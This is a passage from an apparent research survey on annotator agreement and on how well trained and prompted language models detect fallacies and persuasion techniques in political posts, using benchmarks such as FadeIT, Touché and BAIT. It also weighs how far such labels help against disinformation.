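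In the main campaign, annotators said that their work got noticeably worse after about two hours a day. Overall agreement on tweets with three independent annotations was 0.516, but it ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 between batches. Pastor and Oostdijk conclude that agreement depended mainly on who was labelling. Results on the 186 shared tweets support this, since three annotators agreed closely with one another while the other two agreed less with the group. But agreement within one team of three was 0.57, 0.40 and 0.34 on three batches labelled by the same people, so something else must also have mattered, such as harder tweets or fatigue.

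A follow-up by Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, found that readers tend to disagree about tweets that combine reported speech with an evaluation. Many strawmen have this structure, since the writer restates what someone said and then condemns it. The finding gives some reason to expect that even careful annotators will reasonably disagree about strawmen.

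It takes judgement to tell genuine disagreement from inconsistency. Researchers could test for inconsistency by giving annotators some of the same posts again a few weeks later, without their earlier labels. If two annotators who disagreed both repeat their original labels, their disagreement is probably not a slip, but if one switches to the other's label, it may have been. This test would not catch someone who misunderstands a rule in the same way every time, so annotators should also explain their answers.

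*CEI* (2026), a benchmark for understanding indirect speech, suggests looking for patterns in the disagreements instead. In 38 (40%) of the 94 scenarios where three annotators each chose a different emotion for the speaker, the emotions were all positive, all negative or all neutral. This is some evidence that the annotators understood the scenario in a similar way, but it is weaker than it looks because 34 of the 38 were negative and most of the scenarios were unpleasant. In the same way, a FAINA annotator who chooses loaded language and one who chooses appeal to emotion agree that the writer is trying to influence readers' feelings.

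### Agreement and correctness

If annotators can agree for bad reasons, researchers need another way to check the labels. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) studied a campaign in which two teams labelled 22 persuasion techniques in 10,000 memes. Two people labelled each meme separately, then agreed on joint labels with a third person, called a consolidator. Every week, an expert in argumentation relabelled about 100 of the finished memes and discussed the errors with the team.

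In the larger team, annotators did not reliably agree more with the expert in weeks when they agreed more with each other. The analysis covered only about a dozen weeks, so it could have missed a moderate link. Still, the result is a reason not to treat high agreement as proof of good labels.

Discussion between annotators brought the labels closer to the expert's. The kappa between individual annotators and the expert averaged between 0.13 and 0.38, depending on the week. For the joint answers, kappa with the expert was between 0.46 and 0.61.

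The researchers sorted the remaining differences into three types:

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The team missed a technique that the expert found | 1,102 | 55% |
| The team marked a technique that the expert considered absent | 706 | 35% |
| The team and the expert chose different techniques for the same words | 193 | 10% |

Annotators added wrong labels in bursts, often concentrated in a few techniques, and usually made fewer of these errors soon after the expert explained the problem. Missed labels were more persistent. A definition can help annotators who misunderstand a category, but it is less useful when they don't notice the passage at all. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

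Calling all these differences errors also assumes that the expert was right. Other members of the research team informally checked only a sample of the expert's labels. Some of the 1,102 missed techniques may be borderline cases where the expert had a lower threshold for applying a label. If FAINA's annotator B had been the expert and A the trainee, many of their differences over vagueness would have counted as A's mistakes.

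Other studies also suggest that annotators have more trouble noticing a fallacy, or deciding whether a passage is bad enough to count, than naming it. Ramponi and colleagues say the main obstacle to agreement in FAINA was finding the spans. The two experts who labelled comments for Yeh and colleagues had similar trouble. This matters for guideline writers because most of the detail in guidelines is about telling categories apart.

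### Linguistic tests for 25 fallacies

Blodgett and colleagues got much better results by replacing general definitions with tests. For each of 25 fallacies, their guidelines list the people, events or claims an annotator must be able to identify, and the conditions these must meet. The documents were about COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and a 2023 train derailment in Ohio, and a program divided each one into clauses before annotation.

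To label a slippery slope, an annotator has to find someone who starts a chain of events, a starting event and a resulting event. The guidelines then set three tests:

1. Both events are intentional, or the author presents them as intentional.
2. The resulting event is a more extreme version of the starting one.
3. The author presents the starting event as an indirect cause of the resulting one, which would not happen otherwise.

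If all three hold, the label goes on the clause that describes the resulting event. The guidelines' example is a warning that if we allow pet cats, someone will eventually have a pet alligator. The table applies the tests to three invented statements and compares the results with FAINA's definition, which covers exaggerated or improbable consequences.

| Statement | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Slippery slope under the tests? | Slippery slope in FAINA? |
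|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If the mayor gets her 30 km/h limit, she'll ban cars next" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "If the mayor gets her 30 km/h limit, the high street will die" | No | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| "If we give one street free parking, we'll end up giving it to them all, as the last three councils did" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The tests make the first case easy, because two annotators could check each condition and see exactly where they differed. In the second case, the tests exclude a wild prediction because the death of a high street is neither something anyone plans nor an extreme kind of speed limit. In the third, they include a prediction backed by evidence. FAINA annotators skip plausible consequences supported by evidence, but none of the three tests depends on how likely the result is.

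The tests therefore remove confusion about what annotators should look for and replace a difficult judgement about probability with an easier one about form. Good arguments can pass such tests too, as the Fallacy Fork predicts.

Blodgett and colleagues also narrowed the list of fallacies. Annotators had to know the opponent's real position to recognise a strawman, so the team replaced that category with a narrower one, the "straw man generalisation", which requires little outside knowledge. This made sense because they wanted to find signs of misinformation in fast-moving events before anyone knows the facts. However, their agreement figures are therefore weak evidence of how well people can recognise ordinary strawmen in political posts.

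Three annotators with linguistics training independently labelled three of the documents, which contained 194 clauses. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair.

| What the figure measures | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Whether a clause contains a fallacy | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Which label applies, ignoring clauses that both left blank | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

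The range of 0.69 to 0.86 is very high for this kind of work, but most clauses contained no fallacy, and the annotators usually agreed on those. The last row is more relevant to whether a particular label is reliable. However, the final agreed labels for the three documents included only 14 fallacies, so a handful of different decisions could have changed the figures considerably.

The tests may not explain all of the improvement since the 2022 COVID-19 study, which several of the same researchers conducted. In that study, the two linguists used one-sentence definitions of only five fallacies, taken from the Argotario game. They trained for about a week, labelled 23 documents separately, discussed their differences and then labelled two more. Bonial and colleagues concluded that the categories needed further refinement before people or software could tell them apart reliably.

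The earlier categories left a lot to interpretation. One sentence in that study mocks scientists by saying their job would be easy without "this 'needing evidence' stuff". The annotators agreed to label it a red herring, which is a distraction from the issue. Ad hominem would also have been reasonable, because the sentence attacks the scientists' competence. A list of conditions for each category might have helped the annotators choose.

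But the later study also used different documents, smaller units of text and a different set of categories, and had no comparison group working without the tests. Macagno's coders, who also had written tests, agreed unusually well too. Together, the two results make it likely that tests help, but they don't show how much of the gain would remain on short posts with 20 overlapping categories and no fixed units.

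A good compromise would be to keep the tests but add the question they leave out. For a slippery slope, annotators could first check the form, then record separately whether the predicted result is plausible and why. Agreement would probably be high on the form and lower on plausibility. Readers could then see which part of the label annotators disputed.

### One agreed answer or every annotator's labels

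Most fallacy datasets give one answer for each text. When annotators disagree, researchers take a majority vote, let an expert decide or ask the annotators to discuss the text until they agree. FAINA keeps both annotators' labels, and FadeIT's organisers scored software against each set.

The best argument for a single answer is that annotators make mistakes, and keeping every label keeps those mistakes too. A label based on a misread definition doesn't add a valuable perspective. Bassi and colleagues found that joint answers were much closer to an expert's than individual ones. A single answer is also practical, because someone deciding whether to show a warning on a post has to choose yes or no.

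Using a single answer also makes it easier to hold researchers to their own rules. If every disagreement counts as a reasonable difference of opinion, disagreement can't show that a category is badly defined. FAINA's low agreement on vagueness might arise because people read vague posts differently, or because the category combines too many things.

The main argument for keeping every label is that a majority vote discards information that nobody can recover later. In the enthymeme data, "no enthymeme" is the most common answer for 980 tweets, but at least one of the five votes went the other way for 31% of them (about 300). A dataset with only the majority answer would not distinguish these from the roughly 680 unanimous ones. The true rate of disagreement may be higher, because for most tweets two of the five votes came from people who had already seen the original annotators' answers.

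A majority can also agree on a label that other people wouldn't choose. In the game Argotario, one player wrote an argument and others voted on which fallacy it contained. The winning label may depend on who happened to be playing, and Bonial and colleagues point out that it doesn't necessarily reflect a decision that annotators could repeat on new texts.

Keeping all the labels is less informative when there are only two annotators. Suppose 30% of careful readers would call a certain post a strawman, and researchers pick two of them at random:

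- The chance that both leave it unlabelled is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.
- The chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.
- The chance that both label it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

Two annotators may agree more often than not on a post that is clearly open to dispute. Even if readers were evenly split, the two would still agree half of the time. With two annotators, FAINA can therefore show that a passage has at least two reasonable readings, but it can't show how common each reading is, or that a passage with matching labels is uncontroversial. To find out, researchers would need more annotators, at least on a sample of posts.

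Ramponi and colleagues tried to remove only mistakes, but the annotators had to decide through discussion what was a mistake. A more persuasive or senior annotator might convince the other that a reasonable reading was an error. Keeping the labels from before each discussion, as well as the final ones, would let other researchers check how often this happened and whether one person usually gave way.

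The case for keeping every annotator's labels is stronger, provided that the annotators first correct their slips and give a short reason for each disputed label. Anyone who needs a single answer can still derive one from the separate labels, using a method that suits the purpose. A public warning could reasonably require all annotators to agree, while a teacher might prefer the disputed labels. With the "American study" post, for example, a class could accept the vague authority label and argue about whether the claim that follows has any support.

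## What automated detectors learn from these labels

Developers build fallacy detectors in two main ways, both using language models, which are software that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text. They either train a small model on posts that people have labelled, or give a large one descriptions of the categories and have it label posts. Researchers score both kinds of detector against annotators' labels, so a detector scores well by matching those annotators, including their habits and how readily they call something a fallacy.

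### Training a small model

The TiGRO team, which won FadeIT's post-level task, used the first method. Atzeni and colleagues, who made up the team, built the winning system in four steps:

1. They started with AlBERTo, a small model that other researchers had already trained on Italian social media posts.
2. They merged the two annotators' labels, so a post counted as containing a strawman if either annotator had marked one.
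3. They set the model 40 tasks to learn together. Twenty were yes-or-no questions about whether a post contains each category, and the other 20 were about which words express it.
4. They ran the labelled posts through the model, compared its answers with the labels, and adjusted its internal numbers to reduce the errors. They went through the posts 20 times.

The model learns about vagueness as a category only from posts with and without that label. It does not use the written definitions.

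Learning where fallacies occur may have helped the model recognise which posts contain them. A version trained only on post labels scored 52.4 out of 100 on micro-averaged F1, compared with 56.4 for the winning system. But gaps of this size are unreliable with so few posts. On the 231 posts that the team held back during development, the eventual winner scored 53.8, the lowest of the team's three systems. The highest-scoring system got 57.4 on those posts but 48.7 on the test posts.

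### Prompting a large model

In the second method, developers write a prompt, which is a set of instructions, and leave the model itself unchanged. The UNICA team's best entry used a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Ramponi and Tonelli describe the main steps:

1. The team enlarged the labelled collection, partly by having GPT-5.1 write 50 extra posts for each rare category.
2. For each new post, a search program found labelled posts with a similar meaning.
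3. The team put those examples into the prompt along with the new post.
4. The model replied with a list of categories.

Two other teams, RBG-AI and Label, prompted smaller models that anyone can download. RBG-AI gave its model 3, 5 or 10 varied examples. Label had its model write an analysis of each possible fallacy, then score how likely each one was.

Examples can also mislead a model. When Ramponi and colleagues gave examples to two older models, the models tended to copy features such as span length and the number of fallacies. Without examples, those models scored about 22 on posts, half the score of a small trained model.

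### The FadeIT results

Seven teams submitted 25 runs to the February 2026 competition, 16 for whole posts and 9 for spans. A run is one set of predictions for the 288 test posts. The organisers scored each run against each annotator separately and averaged the two results.

TiGRO's trained model had the best micro average. UNICA's prompted model had a lower micro average, 49.7, but the best macro average, 36.8. The table compares their F1 scores on some of the categories.

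| Category | TiGRO (trained) | UNICA (prompted) |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to emotion | 75.5 | 64.2 |
| Loaded language | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| Doubt | 67.2 | 49.3 |
| Name calling | 64.7 | 35.8 |
| Vagueness | 58.9 | 24.1 |
| Ad hominem | 52.4 | 65.1 |
| Slippery slope | 25.0 | 48.0 |
| Appeal to authority | 6.6 | 50.6 |
| Causal oversimplification | 5.0 | 29.9 |
| False dilemma | 0 | 18.4 |
| Strawman | 0 | 0 |

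The prompted model did much better than the trained model on appeals to authority, probably because it had already learned roughly what an authority is. The trained model had to learn this from 97 posts, which might mention a central bank, the Pope or an unnamed study.

The trained model did much better on vagueness. A definition can explain what vagueness is, but not how vague a phrase must be before these two annotators would mark it. Hundreds of labelled posts give some evidence of that threshold, so the trained model's advantage here may come from learning the annotators' habits, which might not help it match anyone else's labels.

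In the span task, the ranking depended on whether near misses earned credit. The official score gave half credit when a detector chose the broader category directly above the right one, such as red herring instead of appeal to authority. PuDy won with 50.9, ahead of TiGRO's 45.0. Without the half credit, TiGRO led by 42.1 to 32.0. PuDy had trained its model to recognise the broader categories too, so it benefited more from the official rule.

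### What always answering "yes" would score

A detector can get a high F1 score on a common category without having learned anything about it. Suppose an annotator has given a label to a share *p* of the posts, and a program answers "yes" for every post. It finds every true case, so its recall is 1. A share *p* of its flags are right, so its precision is *p*. Its F1 score is therefore:

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

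The organisers scored the winner against each annotator separately, and it got 0.71. At least one annotator marked loaded language in 61% of the training posts, so always answering "yes" would score 2 × 0.61 / 1.61, or about 0.76, against the annotators' combined labels. Comparing these two scores is unfair to the winner, because each annotator alone marked loaded language in fewer posts.

The share of posts that an annotator labelled as loaded language can be estimated from Atzeni and colleagues' results on 231 development posts. Their detector flagged 178 of these posts for loaded language. On average, 55.9% of the flags, or about 99.5 posts, matched an annotator's label. These matches made up 91.7% of the posts an annotator had labelled, so each annotator labelled about 108.5 posts on average, or 47% of the 231. Always answering "yes" would therefore give an F1 score of about 0.64.

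The same figures give a rough human score for comparison. Between them, the two annotators labelled 132 of the posts for loaded language. Each labelled about 108.5, so they must have overlapped on about 85 (108.5 + 108.5 − 132). One annotator's labels would therefore score about 0.78 (85 / 108.5) against the other's.

The table repeats these estimates for the five categories on which the winning detector did best in development. It also includes a linear classifier, a much simpler program that Atzeni and colleagues trained for comparison. The classifier takes a ready-made numerical summary of each post and adds up weighted features to choose a label.

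| Category | Posts labelled per annotator | Always "yes" | Linear classifier | Winning detector | The other annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 17% | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Name calling | 22% | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Loaded language | 47% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Appeal to emotion | 47% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Vagueness | 34% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

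The winning detector scored only 0.05 higher than a baseline that always answered "yes" for loaded language, and 0.03 higher for appeals to emotion. The gain was much larger (0.45) for doubt, which often comes with visible signs such as question marks.

Atzeni and colleagues conclude that detectors can probably recognise the common categories from superficial wording, because their linear classifier did nearly as well on them as the winning detector. That is plausible for the "doubt" category, but for loaded language and appeals to emotion, the two programs may score similarly because neither is much better than always answering "yes". The linear classifier is also an imperfect test of whether superficial wording is enough, because its numerical summaries capture some of a post's meaning.

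Frequent categories inflate the overall score too. Suppose a program gave every post the same three labels: loaded language, appeal to emotion and vagueness. Calculated the same way, its micro average on the development posts would be about 0.44, compared with 0.54 for the winning detector. If the test posts were similar, this program would have beaten seven of the 16 post-level runs. Its macro average would be only about 0.09, because it would score zero on the other 17 categories.

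The formula is also useful for rare labels. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on American presidential debates. About 10.5% of the test sentences contained a fallacy, so always answering "yes" would score 0.19. The two teams and two baseline systems in the text results scored between 0.22 and 0.28, a small improvement.

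### Why detectors do better where annotators agree less

The winning FadeIT detector scored 71 on loaded language and 59 on vagueness, but 0 on both strawmen and false dilemmas. FAINA's annotators, by contrast, agreed more on strawmen and false dilemmas (0.56 each) than on loaded language (0.44) or vagueness (0.37).

Part of the explanation is that common categories get higher F1 scores. Another part is that the agreement figures are for spans, while the detector's scores are for whole posts. If one annotator marks "disgrace" and the other marks "lunacy" in the same post, they disagree about the spans but agree that the post contains loaded language. When TiGRO's best span detector had to find the words as well, its scores fell to 47 for loaded language and 33 for vagueness.

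The detector also had far fewer examples of some categories than others. In the training data, 699 posts contained loaded language, 58 contained strawmen and 39 contained false dilemmas. On the development posts, the winning system wrongly flagged two posts as strawmen, missed all 13 real ones and never flagged a false dilemma.

People can recognise many of the same strawmen. A strawman usually takes up most of a post, so few posts contain two. If no post contains more than one, FAINA's span counts imply that one annotator's strawman labels would score about 0.67 when compared with the other's.

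More examples might help, but attempts to add them have had mixed results. Atzeni and colleagues added the 200 English texts from MAFALDA and saw no noticeable improvement. Results got worse when they translated the texts into Italian, perhaps because the writing style and definitions were different. The MALTO team used ChatGPT to paraphrase posts with rare labels. Its run with the paraphrases scored 40.9 and a run without them scored 54.6, although the team also changed how it weighted the categories. A paraphrase can easily lose the distortion that made the original post a strawman but still be labelled as one.

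A shortage of examples can't be the only reason for the low scores on strawmen and false dilemmas. Slogans appeared in 11% of training posts, yet the winner scored 64 on them, probably because many are hashtags. Large models can also draw on what they learned about strawmen in earlier training, but UNICA's run still scored 0 on them. The best strawman score in the competition was 18.5, from one of RBG-AI's prompted models, and the best for false dilemmas was UNICA's 18.4. Always answering "yes" would score about 7 on strawmen and 6 on false dilemmas, so these models had learned something. But the test set probably contained only about 14 posts with a strawman, so one or two different answers would have changed the strawman scores considerably.

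Strawmen are also hard to detect because the post often doesn't include what the opponent really said. Training a detector on more posts wouldn't supply that information.

### Sound arguments that resemble fallacies

A detector that flags every mention of an expert will find many fallacious appeals to authority, but also flag good arguments from expert opinion. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) describes a competition designed to expose this mistake. The organisers used Reddit comments with eight types of fallacy, and chose sound arguments that resemble each type, such as legitimate appeals to authority. The test set had roughly equal numbers of fallacious and sound arguments, so a detector that always answered "fallacy" would get a macro-averaged F1 score of only about 0.33.

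The organisers prepared two versions of each comment. For the "base" version, they rewrote it to make sense without the rest of the discussion. For the "enhanced" version, they rewrote it again, knowing its label, to make the reasoning more explicit.

Their example of a hasty generalisation is a complaint about Honda cars. In the base version, the writer says that a friend's Honda died at 80,000 miles and the transmission in another failed twice, and concludes that the whole brand is overrated. The enhanced version adds that these two cars are "all the proof anyone needs" and that every Honda ever made is the same. This makes the argument worse as well as clearer, because the original writer made the sweeping claim only about Hondas he had been around.

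The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores from the official results published by Touché (2026) for deciding whether an argument is fallacious.

| System | Base text | Enhanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa-large, a small trained model | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Best word-count model | No entry | 0.88 |
| The organisers' simple prompted model | 0.46 | 0.44 |

One possible reason for the higher scores on enhanced text is that it spells out reasoning steps that the original comments leave implicit, so a detector doesn't have to work them out.

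*Label leakage* happens when information about the right answer gets into the material that a detector uses. Someone rewriting a comment that they know is a hasty generalisation may add phrases such as "every single" and "all the proof". A detector can then learn to recognise those phrases instead of the faulty reasoning.

The word-count model's score is good evidence of leakage. The model's predictions are based on which words a comment contains and how unusual they are. It ignores nearly everything about how the words fit together, so it can't detect how an argument is built. Yet it scored higher on the enhanced text than the best system of any kind did on the base text. Nobody entered a word-count model for the base text, so the results do not show how much of the model's score came from the rewriting.

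Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people to make the reasoning explicit without telling them the labels. They could also give some rewriters false labels. If a detector then called a sound argument fallacious because the rewriter believed it was, the detector would be responding to wording the rewriter added.

The base score is a better guide to performance on real posts, which nobody rewrites in advance. Even 0.81 may be too high an estimate, because the organisers had already added missing context from the discussion.

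On enhanced text, the organisers' own prompted model caught 94% of the fallacies but recognised only 13% of the sound arguments as sound, which is the mistake the competition was meant to reveal.

In a second task, detectors classified the type of fallacy in arguments already known to be fallacious. The best entry's F1 score on false dilemmas was 0.73 on base text and 1.00 on enhanced text, although there were only 13 cases. Both scores are far higher than the best FadeIT score of 18.4 out of 100, but the Touché entries had only eight types to choose from and didn't have to detect the fallacy first. Human annotators also tend to find it easier to name a fallacy than to notice one.

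### Names as shortcuts

A detector could also learn to associate a label with particular people or countries. Shultz tested this in *An Entity-Aware Approach to Logical Fallacy Detection in Kremlin Social Media Content* (2023), using RuFal, a collection of 700 English tweets from Russian government accounts. Each tweet has one of 13 fallacy labels.

Shultz used software to replace names with general tags. For example, "Lavrov" and "Sergey Lavrov" (Russia's foreign minister) would both become a tag for a person. He then compared detectors given the names with detectors given only the tags. All had first been trained on LOGIC, a collection of general examples of fallacies. The table gives their F1 scores out of 100.

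| Test | Names kept | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| LOGIC examples | 60.0 | 60.9 |
| Kremlin tweets, without training on such tweets | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| Kremlin tweets, after training on 595 of them | 33.4 | 33.9 |

Removing the names made little difference. On the 105 test tweets, the detector's correct answers rose from 12 to 16 before it was trained on Kremlin tweets, and from 40 to 42 afterwards. The names may have caused some confusion, but these gains are too small to show that the detector relied on them.

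The fall from 60 to about 10 is much more informative, because a detector that had learned to recognise false dilemmas in general should have kept more of its ability when the subject changed to the war in Ukraine. This detector had probably learned patterns specific to the LOGIC examples, although inconsistent labelling could also explain some of the fall.

Training on the tweets may not have taught the detector much about reasoning either. About 30% of the tweets in RuFal have the label "intentional fallacy", so a program that always chose this label would get about 32 of the 105 test tweets right. One of Shultz's examples of this label is a tweet announcing that a patriotic event called "Crimea is in my heart" took place in Yalta. The tweet may be propaganda, but it contains no obvious argument.

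RuFal can't show whether detectors unfairly flag honest tweets that mention Russia, because every tweet in it has a fallacy label.

### Newer large models

By late 2026, more capable models were available than those prompted in FadeIT. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested six more recent models on a related task: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4. The models had to find "cognitive bias triggers", passages in news articles that could lead readers to rely on mental shortcuts. Annotators labelled these passages by their possible effect on readers. The nine triggers include authority bias, where an expert's credentials take the place of evidence, and illusory truth, where repetition makes a claim seem more credible.

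Two trained annotators labelled 50 English articles, and a third person settled the final labels. Each of the six models received a one-line definition of every trigger, with either zero, three or ten labelled articles as examples. The table gives the range of the models' scores, and one annotator's score measured against the other's labels.

| Task | No examples | Ten examples | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
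| Which triggers an article contains (micro F1) | 0.45–0.62 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Articles with exactly the right set of triggers | 0–7% | 5–13% | 36% |
| Where the triggers are (F1) | 0.06–0.15 | 0.17–0.22 | 0.50 |

The models were nearly as good as the annotators at identifying which triggers an article contains, but scored less than half as high at finding the passages where those triggers appear.

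Common triggers also inflate some of these scores. Illusory truth occurs in 45 of the 50 articles, so always answering "yes" would score 0.95, higher than the models' average of 0.89. A program that named the same four triggers for every article (illusory truth, negativity bias, authority bias and illusory correlation) would score 0.59 overall, about the same as most of the models without examples. That program has an advantage, though, because choosing the four most common triggers requires knowing the answers. With illusory truth excluded, naming the same four triggers for every article would score at most 0.48. The models scored 0.55 to 0.60 with ten examples, so they had learned more than which triggers are common.

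Many of their mistakes involved surface cues. With ten examples, the models labelled an average of 30 articles as containing authority bias, although only 19 did. In one article with no triggers, all six marked a sentence that attributed a fact to a public health agency. They also marked a plain report of a death toll as negativity bias, a label meant for passages that give bad news disproportionate weight.

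Fettach and De Bie checked the passages that models had labelled as authority bias but in which no annotator had marked any trigger. Of these, 59% contained a term such as "expert" or "study", compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. They conclude that the models respond to these cues rather than to the mechanism that makes a passage manipulative.

The evidence supports that conclusion for the test as run, but the models may have lacked instructions more than ability. The annotators had a full codebook, which explained that citing an expert does not by itself count as authority bias. The models had only one-line definitions and examples. A fairer comparison would give the models the codebook and ask them to explain how each passage meets its conditions.

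Small trained models still do better than prompted ones in some tests. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* compares prompting and training on Indian news articles, using the same medium-sized model, Mistral Small, for both. With a simple prompt, the model scored 0.26 at finding propaganda spans. Having it write out its reasoning, then reusing the explanations that improved its answers as examples, raised the score to 0.36. Training it on the labels raised the score to 0.41. On an older English collection, however, training had almost no advantage, scoring 0.235 against 0.233 for a method that automatically improves prompts.

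### Political bias

A detector is politically biased if it treats similar rhetoric differently depending on which side uses it. For example, it might flag "lunacy" when the word describes a tax rise but not when it describes a tax cut.

Most of the evidence on political bias in large models comes from tasks other than labelling posts. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions? (2026)* summarises several studies that found models to be left of centre. In one, Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models, and most produced left-leaning answers. But these studies mainly used questionnaires designed for people, and a model that gives left-wing answers on a questionnaire could still label both sides' posts fairly.

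In its summary of earlier research, *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that models showed systematic bias when judging propaganda with anti-American sentiment. It also cites a finding that models label too much text as propaganda and are sensitive to loaded language, name calling and doubt. A detector with that tendency could flag one party more often because its politicians write more bluntly, even if the other party's calmer posts are just as misleading.

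Small trained models can learn their annotators' biases. If both annotators consider "illegal immigrant" loaded but not "undocumented immigrant", the detector will probably learn the same distinction. It could also learn to associate a label with a subject. In FAINA, the words most typical of vagueness and name calling include the ordinary Italian words for migrants, and Label found that knowing a post's topic helped predict its labels. A detector might therefore flag a neutral post partly because it mentions migrants.

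Researchers can't establish bias just by counting flags. If a detector flags 30% of one party's posts and 20% of the other's, the first party may really use more manipulative rhetoric. A better test is to write pairs of posts that differ only in their political side, such as these:

- "Only a lunatic would raise this tax. Either we stop it or the town dies."
- "Only a lunatic would cut this tax. Either we stop it or the town dies."

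The wording gives no reason to treat the two posts differently. If a detector flagged the first version in 60 of 100 such pairs and the second in 40, the post's political side would be affecting its decisions. Researchers should also run each post through the detector several times, because large models can give different answers to the same prompt. Fettach and De Bie saw this even with the setting meant to minimise random variation.

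Swapping the words must not change which label is correct. "Invasion" is loaded when it describes 900 migrants but accurate when it describes Russia's attack on Ukraine, so a detector should label those two uses differently. Researchers could first have reviewers from both political sides check the pairs, and drop any pair where the reviewers thought the two posts deserved different labels.

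## Using fallacy labels against disinformation

The argument for using fallacy labels against disinformation has three premises:

1. Disinformation relies on manipulative rhetoric.
2. Detectors can find that rhetoric.
3. Flagging it reduces the harm.

The second premise is true of only some categories, since the winning FadeIT detector scored 71 out of 100 on loaded language but 0 on strawmen. The argument also needs a fourth premise, that manipulative rhetoric is much less common in honest posts. Otherwise even a perfect detector of such rhetoric would mostly flag people who are not spreading disinformation.

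### Truth and fallacy are separate questions

The invented posts in the table show all four combinations of truth and fallacy.

| | No fallacy | Fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Cars need more room to stop at 50 km/h than at 30, so a lower limit helps drivers avoid children" | "Measles vaccines work. My neighbour had one and never caught measles" |
| **False** | "Polling stations close at six tonight" (they close at ten) | "Phone masts spread COVID-19. Either we pull them down or we all die" |

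Measles vaccines do work, but one healthy neighbour is too little evidence to show it, so an annotator could label that post a hasty generalisation. The post about polling stations could stop thousands of people from voting, and a fact-checker could quickly refute it. But an annotator looking for manipulative rhetoric would probably leave it unlabelled, because it contains no argument and no strong words.

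In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) had five language models look for the six groups of persuasion techniques in news articles and social media posts. On average, the models found at least one group in 92% of the disinformation texts and 72% of the credible ones. These figures support the first premise but count against the fourth. No person checked the techniques in these texts, so the figures include the models' mistakes.

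Simplification, distraction, manipulative wording and attacks on reputation were more common in disinformation than in credible writing. Justification and calls (the group that includes slogans) were about equally common in both. Modzelewski and colleagues point out that credible writers also cite experts, and that a slogan can be persuasive without misleading anyone.

### What official definitions require

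In 2018, the EU's High-Level Expert Group defined disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading information "designed, presented, and promoted to intentionally cause public harm ...". Modzelewski and colleagues adopted this definition. Unlike it, the European Commission's definition includes political gain.

A claim can meet one of these definitions but not the other. A party official who invents a heroic war record for a candidate is seeking political gain, which is enough under the Commission's definition. The expert group's definition applies only if he also means to harm the public or make money.

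Both definitions set conditions on a post's content and its purpose. A fallacy label is some evidence that a post meets the content condition, because a badly argued post can mislead readers even if all its facts are right. The label is very weak evidence about purpose, because a writer can produce the same strawman through an honest mistake or a deliberate lie.

Annotators need more than a list of techniques to apply such a definition. For a collection of nearly 2,000 articles, Modzelewski and colleagues worked with professional fact-checkers, who helped write the guidelines and led three days of training. Two people then assessed each article independently, using debunking methods and fact-checking. If the team could not agree after discussion, it labelled the article "hard to say".

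Definitions of propaganda often require a purpose too. *HQP* (Maarouf, Bär and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition that requires propaganda to be "deliberately designed" to influence people towards predetermined ends. Paid workers labelled 30,000 English posts about the war in Ukraine, following guidelines that counted pro-Russian slurs and slogans as propaganda. They applied the label to a post accusing "Ukraine nazis" of attacking homes, but not to one demanding in capital letters that Russia stop its aggression. A FAINA annotator could easily find a slogan or loaded language in both posts. A technique label cannot replace the HQP label, because the HQP label depends partly on whose campaign a post supports.

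### How common the techniques are in ordinary politics

Members of parliament use persuasion techniques almost as often as people on Russian Telegram channels, at least when they debate controversial subjects. The table gives the results from the 2026 Slavic corpus by Piskorski and colleagues.

| Source | Sentences | Sentences with at least one technique |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian parliament | 4,984 | 50.0% |
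| Polish parliament | 4,515 | 46.3% |
| Russian Telegram posts | 2,074 | 58.7% |

The Telegram posts come from community channels, and some criticise Russian state policy, so the Telegram figure is not a rate for disinformation. Most of the posts concern the war in Ukraine, so the higher rate may reflect the subject or the platform. The parliamentary figures are probably higher than normal, because the researchers chose debates on disputed topics such as abortion and military aid. Even so, the average Polish transcript has about 85 sentences, so a detector that flagged every transcript containing any technique would flag practically all of them.

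*Overview of DIPROMATS 2023*, by Moral, Marco and colleagues, describes a collection of tweets that Chinese, Russian, American and EU authorities posted between January 2020 and March 2021. Annotators looked for 15 techniques and found at least one in 23.4% of 12,012 English tweets and 19.6% of 9,591 Spanish ones. The techniques appear less often in these diplomatic tweets than in the Slavic corpus, but the rates are not directly comparable because the Slavic corpus has a longer list of techniques and a different kind of text.

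The organisers illustrate flag waving with a tweet that describes the European Union as the best example of conflict resolution in the history of the world. They illustrate bandwagoning with one that calls on EU countries to follow Germany in acting against Hizballah. Someone could dispute either tweet without accusing its author of disinformation. Moral and colleagues themselves say that propaganda need not be false.

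### A base-rate example

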